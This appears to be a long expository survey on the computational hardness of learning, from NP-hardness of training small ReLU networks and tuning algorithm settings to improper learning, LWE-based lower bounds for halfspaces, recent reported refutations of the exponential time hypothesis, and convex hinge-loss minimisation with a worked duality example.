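Modern networks mostly use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, w·x + b). *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) summarises what is known about networks with one hidden layer of k such units, whose outputs the network adds or subtracts. For a single unit, minimising the training error is NP-hard when the number of inputs to the unit may grow. Deciding whether a single unit can reach zero error is easy because, much as with halfspaces,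 the conditions are linear. Where the target is positive, w·x + b must equal it, and where the target is zero, w·x + b must be zero or less. With two or more units, even deciding whether zero error is possible is NP-hard.

Those proofs need many inputs, so it was possible that networks with few inputs were easy to train. Froese and Hertrich proved otherwise: with only two inputs, and a target error of zero, training is NP-hard if the number of hidden units may grow. They start from a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three variables and the solver must make exactly one of the three true. They place data points in the plane so that a network with few enough units can only fit them by forming "levees", straight ridges that rise from 0 to 1, stay level and fall back to 0. Each levee takes four units. The points allow a levee at a given place to run in only a handful of directions, and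 the choice of direction encodes a choice in the puzzle. Since the hard question is whether the error can be exactly zero, the result also rules out every multiplicative approximation. (The paper also gives lower bounds on running time, which assume the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The NP-hardness theorem does not use it.)

The network in this theorem has fewer hidden units than there are training examples. A network with at least as many hidden units as examples can fit any data set exactly, provided that identical inputs have identical targets, so deciding whether a perfect fit exists is trivial. This is one reason that NP-hardness doesn't contradict the success of training very large networks in practice.

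Exact training may be harder than any problem in NP. Froese and Hertrich cite a proof by Bertschinger and colleagues that exactly training networks with two inputs and two outputs is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class consists of the problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and is probably larger. Solutions to problems in NP are short and quick to check, but weights that fit the data exactly may be real numbers with no such short description.

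### Few examples, hard search

A 3-term DNF needs little data to learn but requires a hard search. The contrast is starker in a recent result, where the learner chooses just one number. Sharma (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms*, studies tuning an algorithm's settings on sample problems. The settings play the role of the predictor, and an empirical risk minimiser is a choice of settings with the lowest average loss on the samples.

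One example is online matching, where requests arrive one at a time and the algorithm must assign each to a free server or permanently reject it. In Sharma's construction, T small requests come first, and request j can use only server Aⱼ or server Bⱼ. The algorithm has a single setting θ between 0 and 1. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each small request, compares θ with the midpoint of the current interval. If θ is larger, it picks Aⱼ and keeps the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, it picks Bⱼ and keeps the lower half. The T choices therefore give the first T binary digits of θ.

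A large final request then arrives that can run on any one of up to three servers. For each sample problem, those servers can be chosen so that at least one is free exactly when a given clause, such as "digit 1 is 1 or digit 2 is 0 or digit 3 is 1", is true of θ. If the clause is false, the algorithm loses half of the achievable value. A set of sample problems therefore corresponds to a set of clauses, and a setting of θ with zero empirical risk makes every clause true. Finding such a setting is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard.

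On these problems the algorithm can behave in at most 2ᵀ ways, so by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, on the order of T/ε² samples are enough for uniform convergence. With T = 100 the class is no larger than the one with 2¹⁰⁰ members discussed earlier, for which 14,900 examples were enough. Yet unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can even distinguish samples on which some setting has zero loss from samples on which every setting has a loss of at least some fixed constant.

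Sharma notes that the theorem does not apply to the usual simple matching rules, and that the rule in the construction is deliberately expressive, since it keeps a record of its own past to unpack one number into T decisions. The hardness also depends on how many digits each sample problem tests. Exact minimisation is already NP-hard when each tests two, but when each tests only one, the learner can set the digits separately and finish quickly.

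### What the hardness results do not rule out

All of these theorems are about worst cases, and the training sets in the proofs encode graphs and logic puzzles. Pitt and Valiant wrote that their proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions, and that natural families of distributions may still be learnable. A little noise removes some of the hard cases but not others. Sharma also proves that tuning the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, is NP-complete. The task is to choose the strength of the penalty so that the error on held-out data is zero. The proof uses data for which the fitted weights run through (3ᵖ + 1)/2 different patterns of signs as the penalty varies, which is about 1.7 billion for p = 20 features. These data need entries of exponentially different sizes. Adding Gaussian noise to the features reduces the expected number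 of patterns to a polynomial in the size of the data. But one of Sharma's hardness results for integer-programming solvers still holds when every relevant coefficient shifts independently by up to 2.5%.

The theorems also concern proper learners, or at least learners whose output must take a stated form. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory (2025)*, a survey, separates such representation-dependent results from representation-independent ones, which apply to learners with any form of output. Representation-dependent results rest on worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP, while representation-independent results need stronger assumptions, like those used in cryptography, that a problem is hard on average.

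Finally, minimising the 0-1 loss over halfspaces is hard only when the number of features can grow. With a fixed number, it takes polynomial time. He and Little (2023) prove in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that for N points in D dimensions the learner need only test hyperplanes that pass through D of the points. This is enough because a best hyperplane can move until it touches D points without any other point changing sides, and a tiny tilt then puts each touched point on its correct side. The proof assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on a line in the plane. For 100 points in the plane, the learner tests 4,950 lines, each of which takes up to 100 checks. In general the algorithm takes on the order of Nᴰ⁺¹ steps, and measured running times for one to four dimensions grew with N at almost exactly this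 rate. For 150 points in three dimensions, He and Little put the worst case at 1.2 seconds, against an extrapolated 317 years for an earlier exact method.

They compared the exact minimiser with a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, two standard methods that fit a halfspace by minimising a convex loss instead of the 0-1 loss. The table shows the average percentage of errors on the training and test data over five splits, for the six data sets small enough to solve exactly.

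| Data set | Examples | Features | Exact: train / test | SVM: train / test | Logistic regression: train / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | 283 | 3 | 22.7 / 25.6 | 27.8 / 28.8 | 27.6 / 27.7 |
| CA | 72 | 5 | 18.3 / 38.7 | 28.1 / 40.0 | 23.5 / 41.3 |
| CR | 89 | 6 | 4.5 / 16.7 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 9.0 / 17.8 |
| VP | 704 | 2 | 3.1 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 4.0 |
| BT | 502 | 4 | 20.5 / 25.9 | 25.0 / 27.3 | 23.9 / 26.7 |
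| SP | 975 | 3 | 5.5 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 6.3 | 5.9 / 6.3 |

Because the exact minimum is known here, the differences in training error are the optimisation errors of the two standard methods. For the SVM they range from 0.2 to 9.8 percentage points, with an average of 3.9. Most of the exact minimiser's advantage disappears on new data, where its error is on average 0.8 points lower than the SVM's, though higher on CR. On HA its error is also slightly higher than that of linear discriminant analysis, another classical method. On five of the six data sets, the difference in test error between the exact minimiser and the SVM is smaller than the variation from one split to another. The figures support He and Little's conclusion that exact minimisers need not overfit. They are weaker evidence that exact minimisation reduces error on new data, at least with a few hundred examples, where the statistical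 error is large.

The same method handles curved boundaries by treating products of features as extra features. On four artificial datasets of 100 points in the plane, the best quadratic boundary made between 9 and 17 errors, and an SVM with a quadratic boundary made between 17 and 26.

The exponent limits the method, since Nᴰ⁺¹ is about 10⁴⁸⁰ for 57,000 emails and 100 words. On eight larger data sets, with up to 51,433 examples or 27 features, He and Little ran the algorithm on selected subsets of the data, so the result was not guaranteed to be a minimum. The halfspaces still had lower training error than the SVM on all eight data sets and lower test error on seven. On one data set, with 1,146 examples and 19 features, the training error was 20.5%, compared with 30.4% for the SVM. The SVM's optimisation error there was therefore at least about 10 percentage points, and could be larger because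 the true minimum is unknown.

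## Whether another efficient learner can match the guarantee

The mail provider wants a filter with low risk, and the classical guarantee compares that risk with the lowest one in a class. This comparison makes sense even if the filter is outside the class. Yet most of the hardness theorems for 3-term rules, halfspaces and small networks apply only to proper learners, which must output a predictor from the class. An improper learner may output any predictor that labels new emails efficiently, so it can search a different set of rules in which a good one is easier to find.

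The argument with the three brackets also applies to a learner that minimises the empirical risk over a larger class H′ that contains H. The best predictor in H, h*, also belongs to H′, so the minimiser makes no more training errors than h* does, and uniform convergence over H′ bounds its risk by R(h*) + 2ε. The learner usually needs more data because H′ is larger, and it saves time only if minimising over H′ is easier than minimising over H.

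### Learning a 3-term DNF as a 3-CNF

Fitting a 3-term DNF to data is NP-hard, by the reduction from graph colouring. A 3-CNF swaps the roles of AND and OR. It is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of at most three conditions, such as "contains *prize* or contains *transfer* or lacks *invoice*".

Every 3-term DNF is equivalent to a 3-CNF with one clause for each way of choosing one condition from each of the three terms. Each clause joins its three chosen conditions with OR. The rule from the colouring example had the terms "words 2 and 3", "words 1, 3 and 4" and "words 1, 2 and 4", which give 2 · 3 · 3 = 18 clauses, such as "word 2 or word 3 or word 4". If an email satisfies one of the terms, it satisfies every condition in that term, and each clause contains one of those conditions, so all the clauses hold. If the email fails all three terms, it fails some condition in each, and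 the clause made of those three conditions is false.

A simple deletion algorithm finds a 3-CNF that fits the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version with the labels reversed.

1. Start with every possible clause of up to three conditions.
2. For each spam email in the sample, delete every clause that the email violates.
3. Mark a new email as spam if it satisfies all the remaining clauses.

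Suppose some 3-term DNF labels every email correctly. Every spam email satisfies all the clauses of the equivalent 3-CNF, so the algorithm never deletes those clauses. Every legitimate email violates at least one of them, so the output labels it as legitimate. The algorithm deletes every clause that a spam email in the sample violates, so the output labels those emails as spam. The output therefore makes no errors on the sample.

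This algorithm fits the training set built from any graph, whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring. For an edge between vertices i and j, the clause "word i or word j" is true of every vertex email, which lacks only one word, and false of that edge's email, which lacks both. The algorithm keeps all such clauses, so it fits even the ten emails that no 3-term DNF fits. A perfect fit therefore gives no information about whether a 3-colouring exists, and the reduction does not apply.

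The guarantee for the efficient learner, which outputs a 3-CNF, requires more examples. For a 3-term DNF over 100 words, the finite-class formula for the realisable setting gives about 3,330 examples for a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Zhao bounds the number of clauses in a 3-CNF by (2 · 100)³, or 8 million. Each clause may be included or omitted, so there are at most 2^8,000,000 formulas, and the finite-class formula gives about 55 million examples. A more careful count finds 1,313,600 distinct clauses, which reduces this to about 9.1 million. Checking every clause against 9.1 million emails takes about 10¹³ steps, or a few hours on one processor, whereas there are about 10¹⁴³ three-term rules to search. These sample sizes are all upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that a fast learner needs more data than a slow one.

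The same identity turns a DNF with k terms into a k-CNF. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed k, but the polynomial grows quickly with k. With ten terms and 100 words, there are about 2 · 10¹⁶ clauses with ten conditions each, too many to list.

A larger class does not always require much more data. Halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1 are NP-hard to fit, but an improper learner can use linear programming to fit an ordinary halfspace instead. With 100 words as features, the class of all halfspaces has VC dimension 101. The restricted class has VC dimension at least 100, because its rules of the form "spam if all of these words occur" can produce every possible labelling of the 100 emails that each lack exactly one word. Learning the larger class therefore takes almost no extra data here.

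Like linear programming for halfspaces, the deletion algorithm depends on the realisable setting. If a user mistakenly reports a legitimate email as spam, the algorithm removes every clause that the email violates, which may include clauses of the correct rule.

### Trading data for time

Blumer and colleagues suggested at the end of their 1989 paper that there might be general trade-offs between the number of examples and the effort needed to find a predictor that fits them. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron later constructed the first case of such a trade-off, using assumptions from cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs one that needs only an assumption about NP.

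Their class comes from the satisfiability problem, SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula φ over n true-or-false variables can be made true by some assignment. 3-SAT is the special case in which φ is a 3-CNF formula. Both problems are NP-hard.

The class has one predictor for each formula φ. If φ has satisfying assignments, its predictor uses the first in dictionary order, a string of n bits. An error-correcting code stretches this string to cn bits, for some constant c, so that a decoder can recover the assignment even when a small fixed fraction of the bits is wrong. An input to the predictor is a pair (ψ, i), where ψ is a formula and i is a position in the encoded string. The predictor for φ outputs bit i of the encoded string if ψ is φ, and 0 otherwise. If φ has no satisfying assignment, its predictor always outputs 0.

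This class has VC dimension 1. If two inputs contain different formulas, no predictor outputs 1 on both. If they contain the same formula φ, every predictor except the one for φ outputs 0 on both, so the class produces at most two of the four possible labellings.

A learner with unlimited time needs very little data. Suppose the correct predictor outputs 1 on at least a tenth of the inputs. Then a sample of 30 has at least a 95% chance (about 96% at exactly a tenth) of containing an example labelled 1. That example includes φ, so the learner can try all 2ⁿ assignments, find the first that satisfies φ and reconstruct the predictor exactly. If no example is labelled 1, the learner outputs 0 everywhere. Its risk is therefore at most 10% with at least 95% confidence.

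A learner can be fast if it has more data. It stores the inputs labelled 1 and outputs 1 on exactly those, like the filter that flags only exact copies of known spam. Memorising works here because the correct predictor outputs 1 on at most cn inputs. The learner's output is therefore one of at most 2^(cn) functions, so the finite-class formula applies. For n = 100 and a code that doubles the length, this learner needs about 1,400 examples.

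Blanc and colleagues then showed that a fast learner cannot learn from very few examples. Given a learner that needs only m examples, the following procedure tests whether a formula φ has a satisfying assignment.

1. Choose m random positions in the encoded string, and pair each with φ to form m inputs.
2. Guess a label, 0 or 1, for each input.
3. Run the learner on these examples, and evaluate its predictor at all cn positions.
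4. Decode the resulting string, and check whether it satisfies φ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 2^m possible guesses.

If φ has a satisfying assignment, one of the guesses matches the true encoding. Given that guess, the learner probably returns a predictor with few enough errors for the decoder to correct, so the check succeeds. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the check always fails.

The procedure takes about 2^m times as long as the learner. For formulas of size 1,000 and a learner that needs 20 examples, it runs the learner about a million times. When m grows only like log n, the number of repetitions is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-time learner would give an efficient randomised algorithm for SAT. Such an algorithm exists only if RP = NP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. If RP and NP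 differ, as Pitt and Valiant also had to assume, every learner that uses on the order of log n examples needs more than polynomial time. The procedure uses only the predictor's outputs, so the result covers improper learners too. When m is close to n, the 2^m guesses take as long as trying every assignment, so the argument does not rule out the fast learner that memorises.

The same trade-off holds for a modified class when learners only have to succeed on uniformly random inputs, although the VC dimension of that class can be as large as n.

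The result also completes the proof that efficient learning with the classical amount of data is possible for all "NP-enumerable" classes if and only if RP = NP. A class is NP-enumerable if an efficient algorithm, given answers to NP questions, could generate its members from short codes. Nearly all the classes that theorists study are of this kind. Pitt and Valiant had observed that if RP = NP, a learner could minimise empirical risk efficiently for every such class. In the realisable setting, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension would then be enough for a polynomial-time learner. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse with an NP-enumerable class of VC dimension 1. If RP ≠ NP, no number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension is enough to learn this class efficiently.

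Applebaum, Barak and Xiao proved in 2008 that if certain standard kinds of reduction showed improper learning to be NP-hard regardless of the amount of data, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to a low level. Most researchers think it does not collapse, so this stronger result would be difficult to obtain. Blanc and colleagues avoid this barrier only because their reduction fails for learners with plenty of examples. Theorems about learners with unlimited data therefore start from other assumptions, mostly cryptographic ones.

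### Problems that more data does not make easy

Kearns and Valiant showed that learning logical formulas and finite automata is hard if breaking the RSA cipher is hard. Their argument turns a cipher into a learning problem. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt as many random bits as they like and label each ciphertext with the bit that produced it. A learner that predicts the labels of new ciphertexts breaks the cipher, whatever form its predictor takes. So if the cipher is secure, a class that contains the decryption function has no efficient learner.

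Klivans and Sherstov applied the method to intersections of halfspaces, which are rules that require an email to pass several linear tests. Under an assumption about lattices, they showed that intersections of n^c halfspaces over n features are hard to learn for every constant c > 0, even when the data has no noise and the learner may return a different kind of rule. As Zhao explains, a network with one hidden layer of threshold units can represent such an intersection, so these networks are also hard to learn. This is a much stronger obstacle than the NP-hardness of fitting a three-unit network, which applies only to learners that must return such a network.

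*Noisy parities* are among the simplest examples. A parity rule labels an email +1 if it contains an odd number of the words in a secret set. A vocabulary of 100 words gives 2¹⁰⁰ parities, so the 14,900 emails calculated earlier for a class of that size are enough to estimate all their risks to within 0.05. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 with one unknown bit per word, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly.

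Now suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%. Elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate. The sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time, and the sum of twenty more than 49% of the time. The fastest known method, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, reduces this error by adding fewer equations, but it needs an enormous number of examples to choose them from. It takes time 2^O(n/log n) for n words, where O hides a constant factor, so it is only slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ sets.

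An improper learner would not help when the inputs are uniformly random. Goldreich and Levin's technique can convert any predictor that agrees with a parity noticeably more often than chance into a short list of sets that includes the secret one. Fresh examples then identify the secret set.

Learning with errors (LWE) extends noisy parity to moduli larger than 2. The solver receives random vectors a₁, a₂, … and noisy products bᵢ = aᵢ·s + eᵢ (mod p), where each eᵢ is a small random error, and has to find the secret vector s. Regev introduced LWE in 2005. In the text of his paper reposted in 2024, *On Lattices, Learning with Errors*, he describes noisy parity as the case p = 2 and reports that the best algorithm he knew of for LWE takes time 2^O(n), where n is the number of entries in s.

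Regev showed that an algorithm that solves random LWE instances would also solve certain standard lattice problems on every instance, including the hardest. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors, and one such problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector to within a factor polynomial in the dimension. No comparable result from a standard problem is known for noisy parity, so LWE is a more secure foundation.

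### Halfspaces when no halfspace is perfect

Guruswami and Raghavendra's theorem about noisy data applies only to learners that output a halfspace. In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2023) shows that, under the lattice assumption, no efficient learner can be guaranteed to match the best halfspace, even if it may output any kind of predictor. For data with M features, no polynomial-time learner is then guaranteed an error below ½ − 1/Mᵃ, however large the constant a, even when the best halfspace's error is as small as exp(−(log M)^(1−c)), for a constant c between 0 and 1. That error tends to zero as M grows, though more slowly than any negative power of M.

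The hard data contain a hidden direction w. The points labelled +1 follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in n dimensions, restricted to thin, evenly spaced slabs perpendicular to w. The points labelled −1 follow the same distribution, restricted to slabs shifted by half the spacing. Someone who knows w can separate the two kinds of slab with a polynomial that changes sign between one slab and the next. If the lattice assumption holds, an efficient algorithm that does not know w cannot distinguish these data from an ordinary Gaussian cloud with labels decided by coin tosses. An efficient learner that found a predictor with an error noticeably below one half could distinguish them, because no predictor can do better than one half on coin tosses.

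A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. If the learner receives every product up to the required degree as a separate feature, the polynomial becomes a halfspace over M features. Tiegel chooses n to be about (log M)^(1+c), for a constant c > 0, so that M is large enough to include all these products but time polynomial in M is still not enough to find the hidden direction.

The result leaves a narrow range in which efficient learning is possible. If the best halfspace has an error of order (log M)/M, a random sample of a few times M examples contains no mislabelled ones with probability about 1 over a power of M, so a learner can draw many such samples, fit a halfspace to each by linear programming and keep the one that does best on fresh data.

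Real email is unlikely to resemble alternating slabs, and the problem is easier for simpler data such as Gaussian inputs. For these, Kalai and colleagues have an algorithm that comes within ε of the best halfspace in time M^O(1/ε²). This is polynomial for any fixed ε but impractical, since the exponent is of the order of 100 when ε = 0.1. Tiegel showed that the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε² under the same lattice assumption, even for an improper learner. For inputs that are uniformly random strings of 0s and 1s, a substantially better exponent would give an algorithm for noisy parities far faster than that of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

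*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) simplifies the problem further by considering only halfspaces whose hyperplane passes through the origin. It shows that if LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within 1/(log d)^(½+c) of the best on data with d features, for any constant c > 0. In the paper's construction, the labels alternate in stripes perpendicular to the secret vector. A halfspace facing along that vector does slightly better than chance, because each stripe contains a little more of the Gaussian data than the next one out. A learner that could find this advantage would distinguish LWE data from random numbers.

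Huang and Juba require the learner to output a halfspace, so their theorem, unlike Tiegel's, does not cover improper learners. The best known polynomial-time algorithms for their problem come within any fixed additive error of the best halfspace, or within a constant multiple of its error. Algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows like d^(log d), reduce the additive error to the order of 1/√(log d). The lower bound almost matches this figure, but a gap remains between what polynomial-time algorithms achieve and what the theorem excludes. For a million features, 1/√(log d) is about 0.27, so these results describe how errors scale and do not tell a provider what accuracy to expect.

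Hardness results for other learning problems also assume that LWE is hard. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) gives such results for decision trees and juntas (functions that depend on only a few of their inputs), and lists earlier ones for mixtures of Gaussian distributions and for halfspaces under a milder kind of noise.

### Which assumptions still hold

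These theorems are conditional, and some of the conditions changed in the autumn of 2026. P versus NP is still open in December 2026, and *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) suggests that the usual axioms of mathematics may be unable to settle it. The hardness results for proper learning of 3-term DNFs and halfspaces are therefore unchanged, as is the basic trade-off of Blanc and colleagues.

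The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. It stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both run in time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which contradicts ETH. The algorithms also work for clauses of any fixed length, and they count satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether one exists. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the strong version of ETH is also false, because it implies the ordinary one. The strong version states that no algorithm can improve on 2ⁿ by a fixed factor in the exponent for all clause lengths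 at once.

Both laboratories produced formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's formal proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but it still refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a research model working without human input discovered the paper's core algorithm on 16 October. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof in November.

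Blanc and colleagues sharpened their trade-off by assuming a randomised version of ETH. Under that assumption, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm with δn examples could learn their SAT class in time 2^(δn), although a constant multiple of n examples was enough for a fast learner. That lower bound is now known to be false. A learner can identify φ from one example labelled 1. It can then run the new algorithm repeatedly, fixing one variable at a time, to find the first satisfying assignment in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n.

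They also had an even sharper version, with a gap of any polynomial size, but it assumed that some problems in NP need time exponential in the running time of their checkers. This assumption fails too. Fortnow cites a consequence of the new algorithm, noticed by Bernardo Subercaseaux, that any problem checkable in time T on a standard Turing machine can be solved in time exponential only in something smaller than T. The lower bounds on training time that Froese and Hertrich derived from ETH are also no longer supported. Fortnow points out that a statement may still be true after its proof from ETH has failed.

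A slightly weaker form of the sharp trade-off holds under a weaker assumption. In 1990 Stearns and Hunt conjectured that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, since their exponent exceeds n^(1−ε) once n is large enough. Brunner and colleagues showed that the conjecture is equivalent to the corresponding statement about 3-SAT and its number of variables, known as Weak ETH, and extended their results to randomised algorithms. Combining the randomised conjecture with the guessing procedure of Blanc and colleagues gives this weaker lower bound. For example, no learner can use n^0.99 examples and run in time 2^(n^0.99), because it would then solve SAT faster than the conjecture allows. A constant multiple of n examples is still enough for the learner that memorises.

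The refutation has no effect on computation in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the settings in OpenAI's paper, the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated bound does something other than exhaustive search only on formulas with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. The algorithm also does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables.

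In November 2026, Anthropic cast doubt on some lattice assumptions by announcing a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, which cryptographers use to make ciphers more efficient, and that it applies to versions of LWE with this structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice ciphers, structured or unstructured.

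The attack does not affect the hardness results for halfspaces, because they rely on plain LWE or on general lattice problems, neither of which assumes algebraic structure. If someone extended the attack to unstructured lattices, Tiegel's theorem would no longer apply to learners with quantum computers. Quasi-polynomial time in n is less than polynomial time in M, because n is only slightly larger than log M in the construction.

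CIRG also mentions separate attacks that use the refutation of ETH to solve structured lattice problems slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers. Even if such a speed-up extended to plain LWE, the theorems of Tiegel and of Huang and Juba would still hold. They require only the assumption that no algorithm reduces the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.9, and the speed-up would reduce it only by a logarithmic factor. But it would refute one of the two assumptions in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, which is that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^o(n).

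Some hardness results do not rely on lattices. In 2016, before Tiegel, Daniely used a conjecture about random logical formulas to prove that improper learning of halfspaces is hard at the same error levels. In the same year, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used a similar conjecture for DNF formulas without a fixed limit on the number of terms, to which the 3-CNF method does not extend. *On Learning vs. Refutation* states this second conjecture as follows: for every constant c there is a clause length k such that no polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, prove that a random k-SAT formula with n^c clauses is unsatisfiable. The new SAT algorithms can prove such formulas unsatisfiable, but they take far more than polynomial time, so the conjecture is still open.

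## How convexity makes the minimiser computable

Improper learners get round the hardness of minimisation by changing the set of predictors. Another way is to change the loss. A small change in the weights usually leaves the 0-1 loss unaltered, which gives a search no sign of which way to go. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss instead. For an email with word counts x and label y, weights w incur the loss

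max(0, 1 − y(w·x)).

An email on the correct side of the hyperplane by a large enough margin has zero hinge loss. Otherwise the loss rises linearly as w·x moves in the wrong direction. (The constant b can be one of the weights, attached to an extra feature that always equals 1.) The risk of a filter is then its expected hinge loss, and a low risk does not by itself mean that the filter makes as few mistakes as possible. But the provider can find the minimum and prove that it has come close.

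### Convex sets and functions

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The length of a weight vector w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weight vectors of length at most B form a ball, which is convex. The vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1 do not form a convex set, because the midpoint of two different ones has at least one entry equal to ½.

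A function f on a convex set is convex if, for all points w and v in the set and every t between 0 and 1,

f((1 − t)w + tv) ≤ (1 − t)·f(w) + t·f(v).

The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Sums and averages of convex functions are convex, and so is the largest of several convex functions. The hinge loss on one email is the larger of two linear functions of w, so it is convex, and so is the average hinge loss on any training set. This holds even when users have mislabelled some of the emails, the case in which the fewest-errors problem is NP-hard.

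The 0-1 loss is not convex, even with a single email and a single word. Suppose the email is spam and contains the word once. The loss is 1 at w = −3, 1 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1. Since −1 lies halfway between −3 and 1, convexity would require a loss of at most ½ there.

### Why every local minimum is global

A local minimum is a point where no sufficiently small move lowers the function. Suppose w is a local minimum of a convex function f and some point v has a lower value. Moving a fraction t of the way from w to v gives a value of at most (1 − t)·f(w) + t·f(v), which is below f(w) for every t above zero. So arbitrarily small moves from w lower the function, which contradicts w being a local minimum, and therefore no such v exists.

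The moves have to include all directions, because a heuristic that changes one weight at a time can get stuck even on a convex function. For example, f = |w₁ − w₂| + 0.1·|w₁ + w₂| equals 0.2 at the point (1, 1). Changing either weight alone raises the first term by more than it can lower the second, but moving both weights to 0 together reduces f to 0.

Without convexity, a limit on how steep a function is does not help much in finding its minimum. Chewi states a lower bound for functions of d weights, each between 0 and 1, whose value changes by no more than the largest change in any single weight. A deterministic method that only evaluates the function needs at least ⌊1/(2ρ)⌋ᵈ evaluations to guarantee a value within ρ of the minimum. With 100 weights and ρ = 0.05, that is 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Versions of the result hold for methods that also use gradients or make random choices.

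### A lower bound from one gradient

The gradient g of f at w lists the slope of f with respect to each weight. Rearranging the definition of convexity gives, for any other point v,

f(v) ≥ f(w) + [f(w + t(v − w)) − f(w)] / t.

As t shrinks to zero, the fraction approaches the slope of f at w in the direction of v, which is g·(v − w). Therefore

f(v) ≥ f(w) + g·(v − w) for every v.

The right-hand side depends only on the value and slope of f at w, yet it gives a lower bound on f at points the learner has never visited. A local search on the 0-1 loss gives no such bound, so the provider whose heuristic reached a training error of 12% could not tell whether the minimum was 11.5% or 3%.

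Suppose the provider restricts the weights to length at most 5 and finds a filter w with an average hinge loss of 0.30, where the gradient g has length 0.002. Any two permitted weight vectors are at most 10 apart, so g·(v − w) is at least −0.02 for every permitted v, and by convexity the minimum loss is at least 0.28. The provider therefore knows that the optimisation error ρ is at most 0.02 without knowing the minimiser.

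The hinge loss has kinks, where the slope jumps and no gradient exists. At a kink, any vector g that satisfies the inequality for every v can replace the gradient, and such a vector is called a subgradient. There can be many of them. For f(w) = |w|, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient at w = 0. With slope 0, the inequality gives f(v) ≥ 0, so 0 is the minimum. With slope 1, it gives only f(v) ≥ v, which on the interval from −5 to 5 yields the useless lower bound −5. A learner can do better by averaging several lower bounds, since the average is also a lower bound.

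### A duality gap on four emails

Take four emails with two features, each a word count measured relative to a typical message, so that negative values can occur.

| Email | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | spam |
| B | (0, 2) | spam |
| C | (−1, −1) | not spam |
| D | (1, 1) | not spam |

D lies exactly halfway between A and B, so no halfspace labels all four correctly. The soft-margin support vector machine, here without a constant, minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on long weight vectors:

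P(w) = 0.05·‖w‖² + ¼·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)).

For any number a between 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − z) is at least a(1 − z). Choose one such number aᵢ for each email and write u = ¼·Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ. Then for every w,

P(w) ≥ 0.05·‖w‖² + ¼·Σ aᵢ − w·u.

The right-hand side is a simple quadratic function of w, which is lowest at w = 10u. No weight vector can therefore bring P below

D(a) = ¼·Σ aᵢ − 5·‖u‖².

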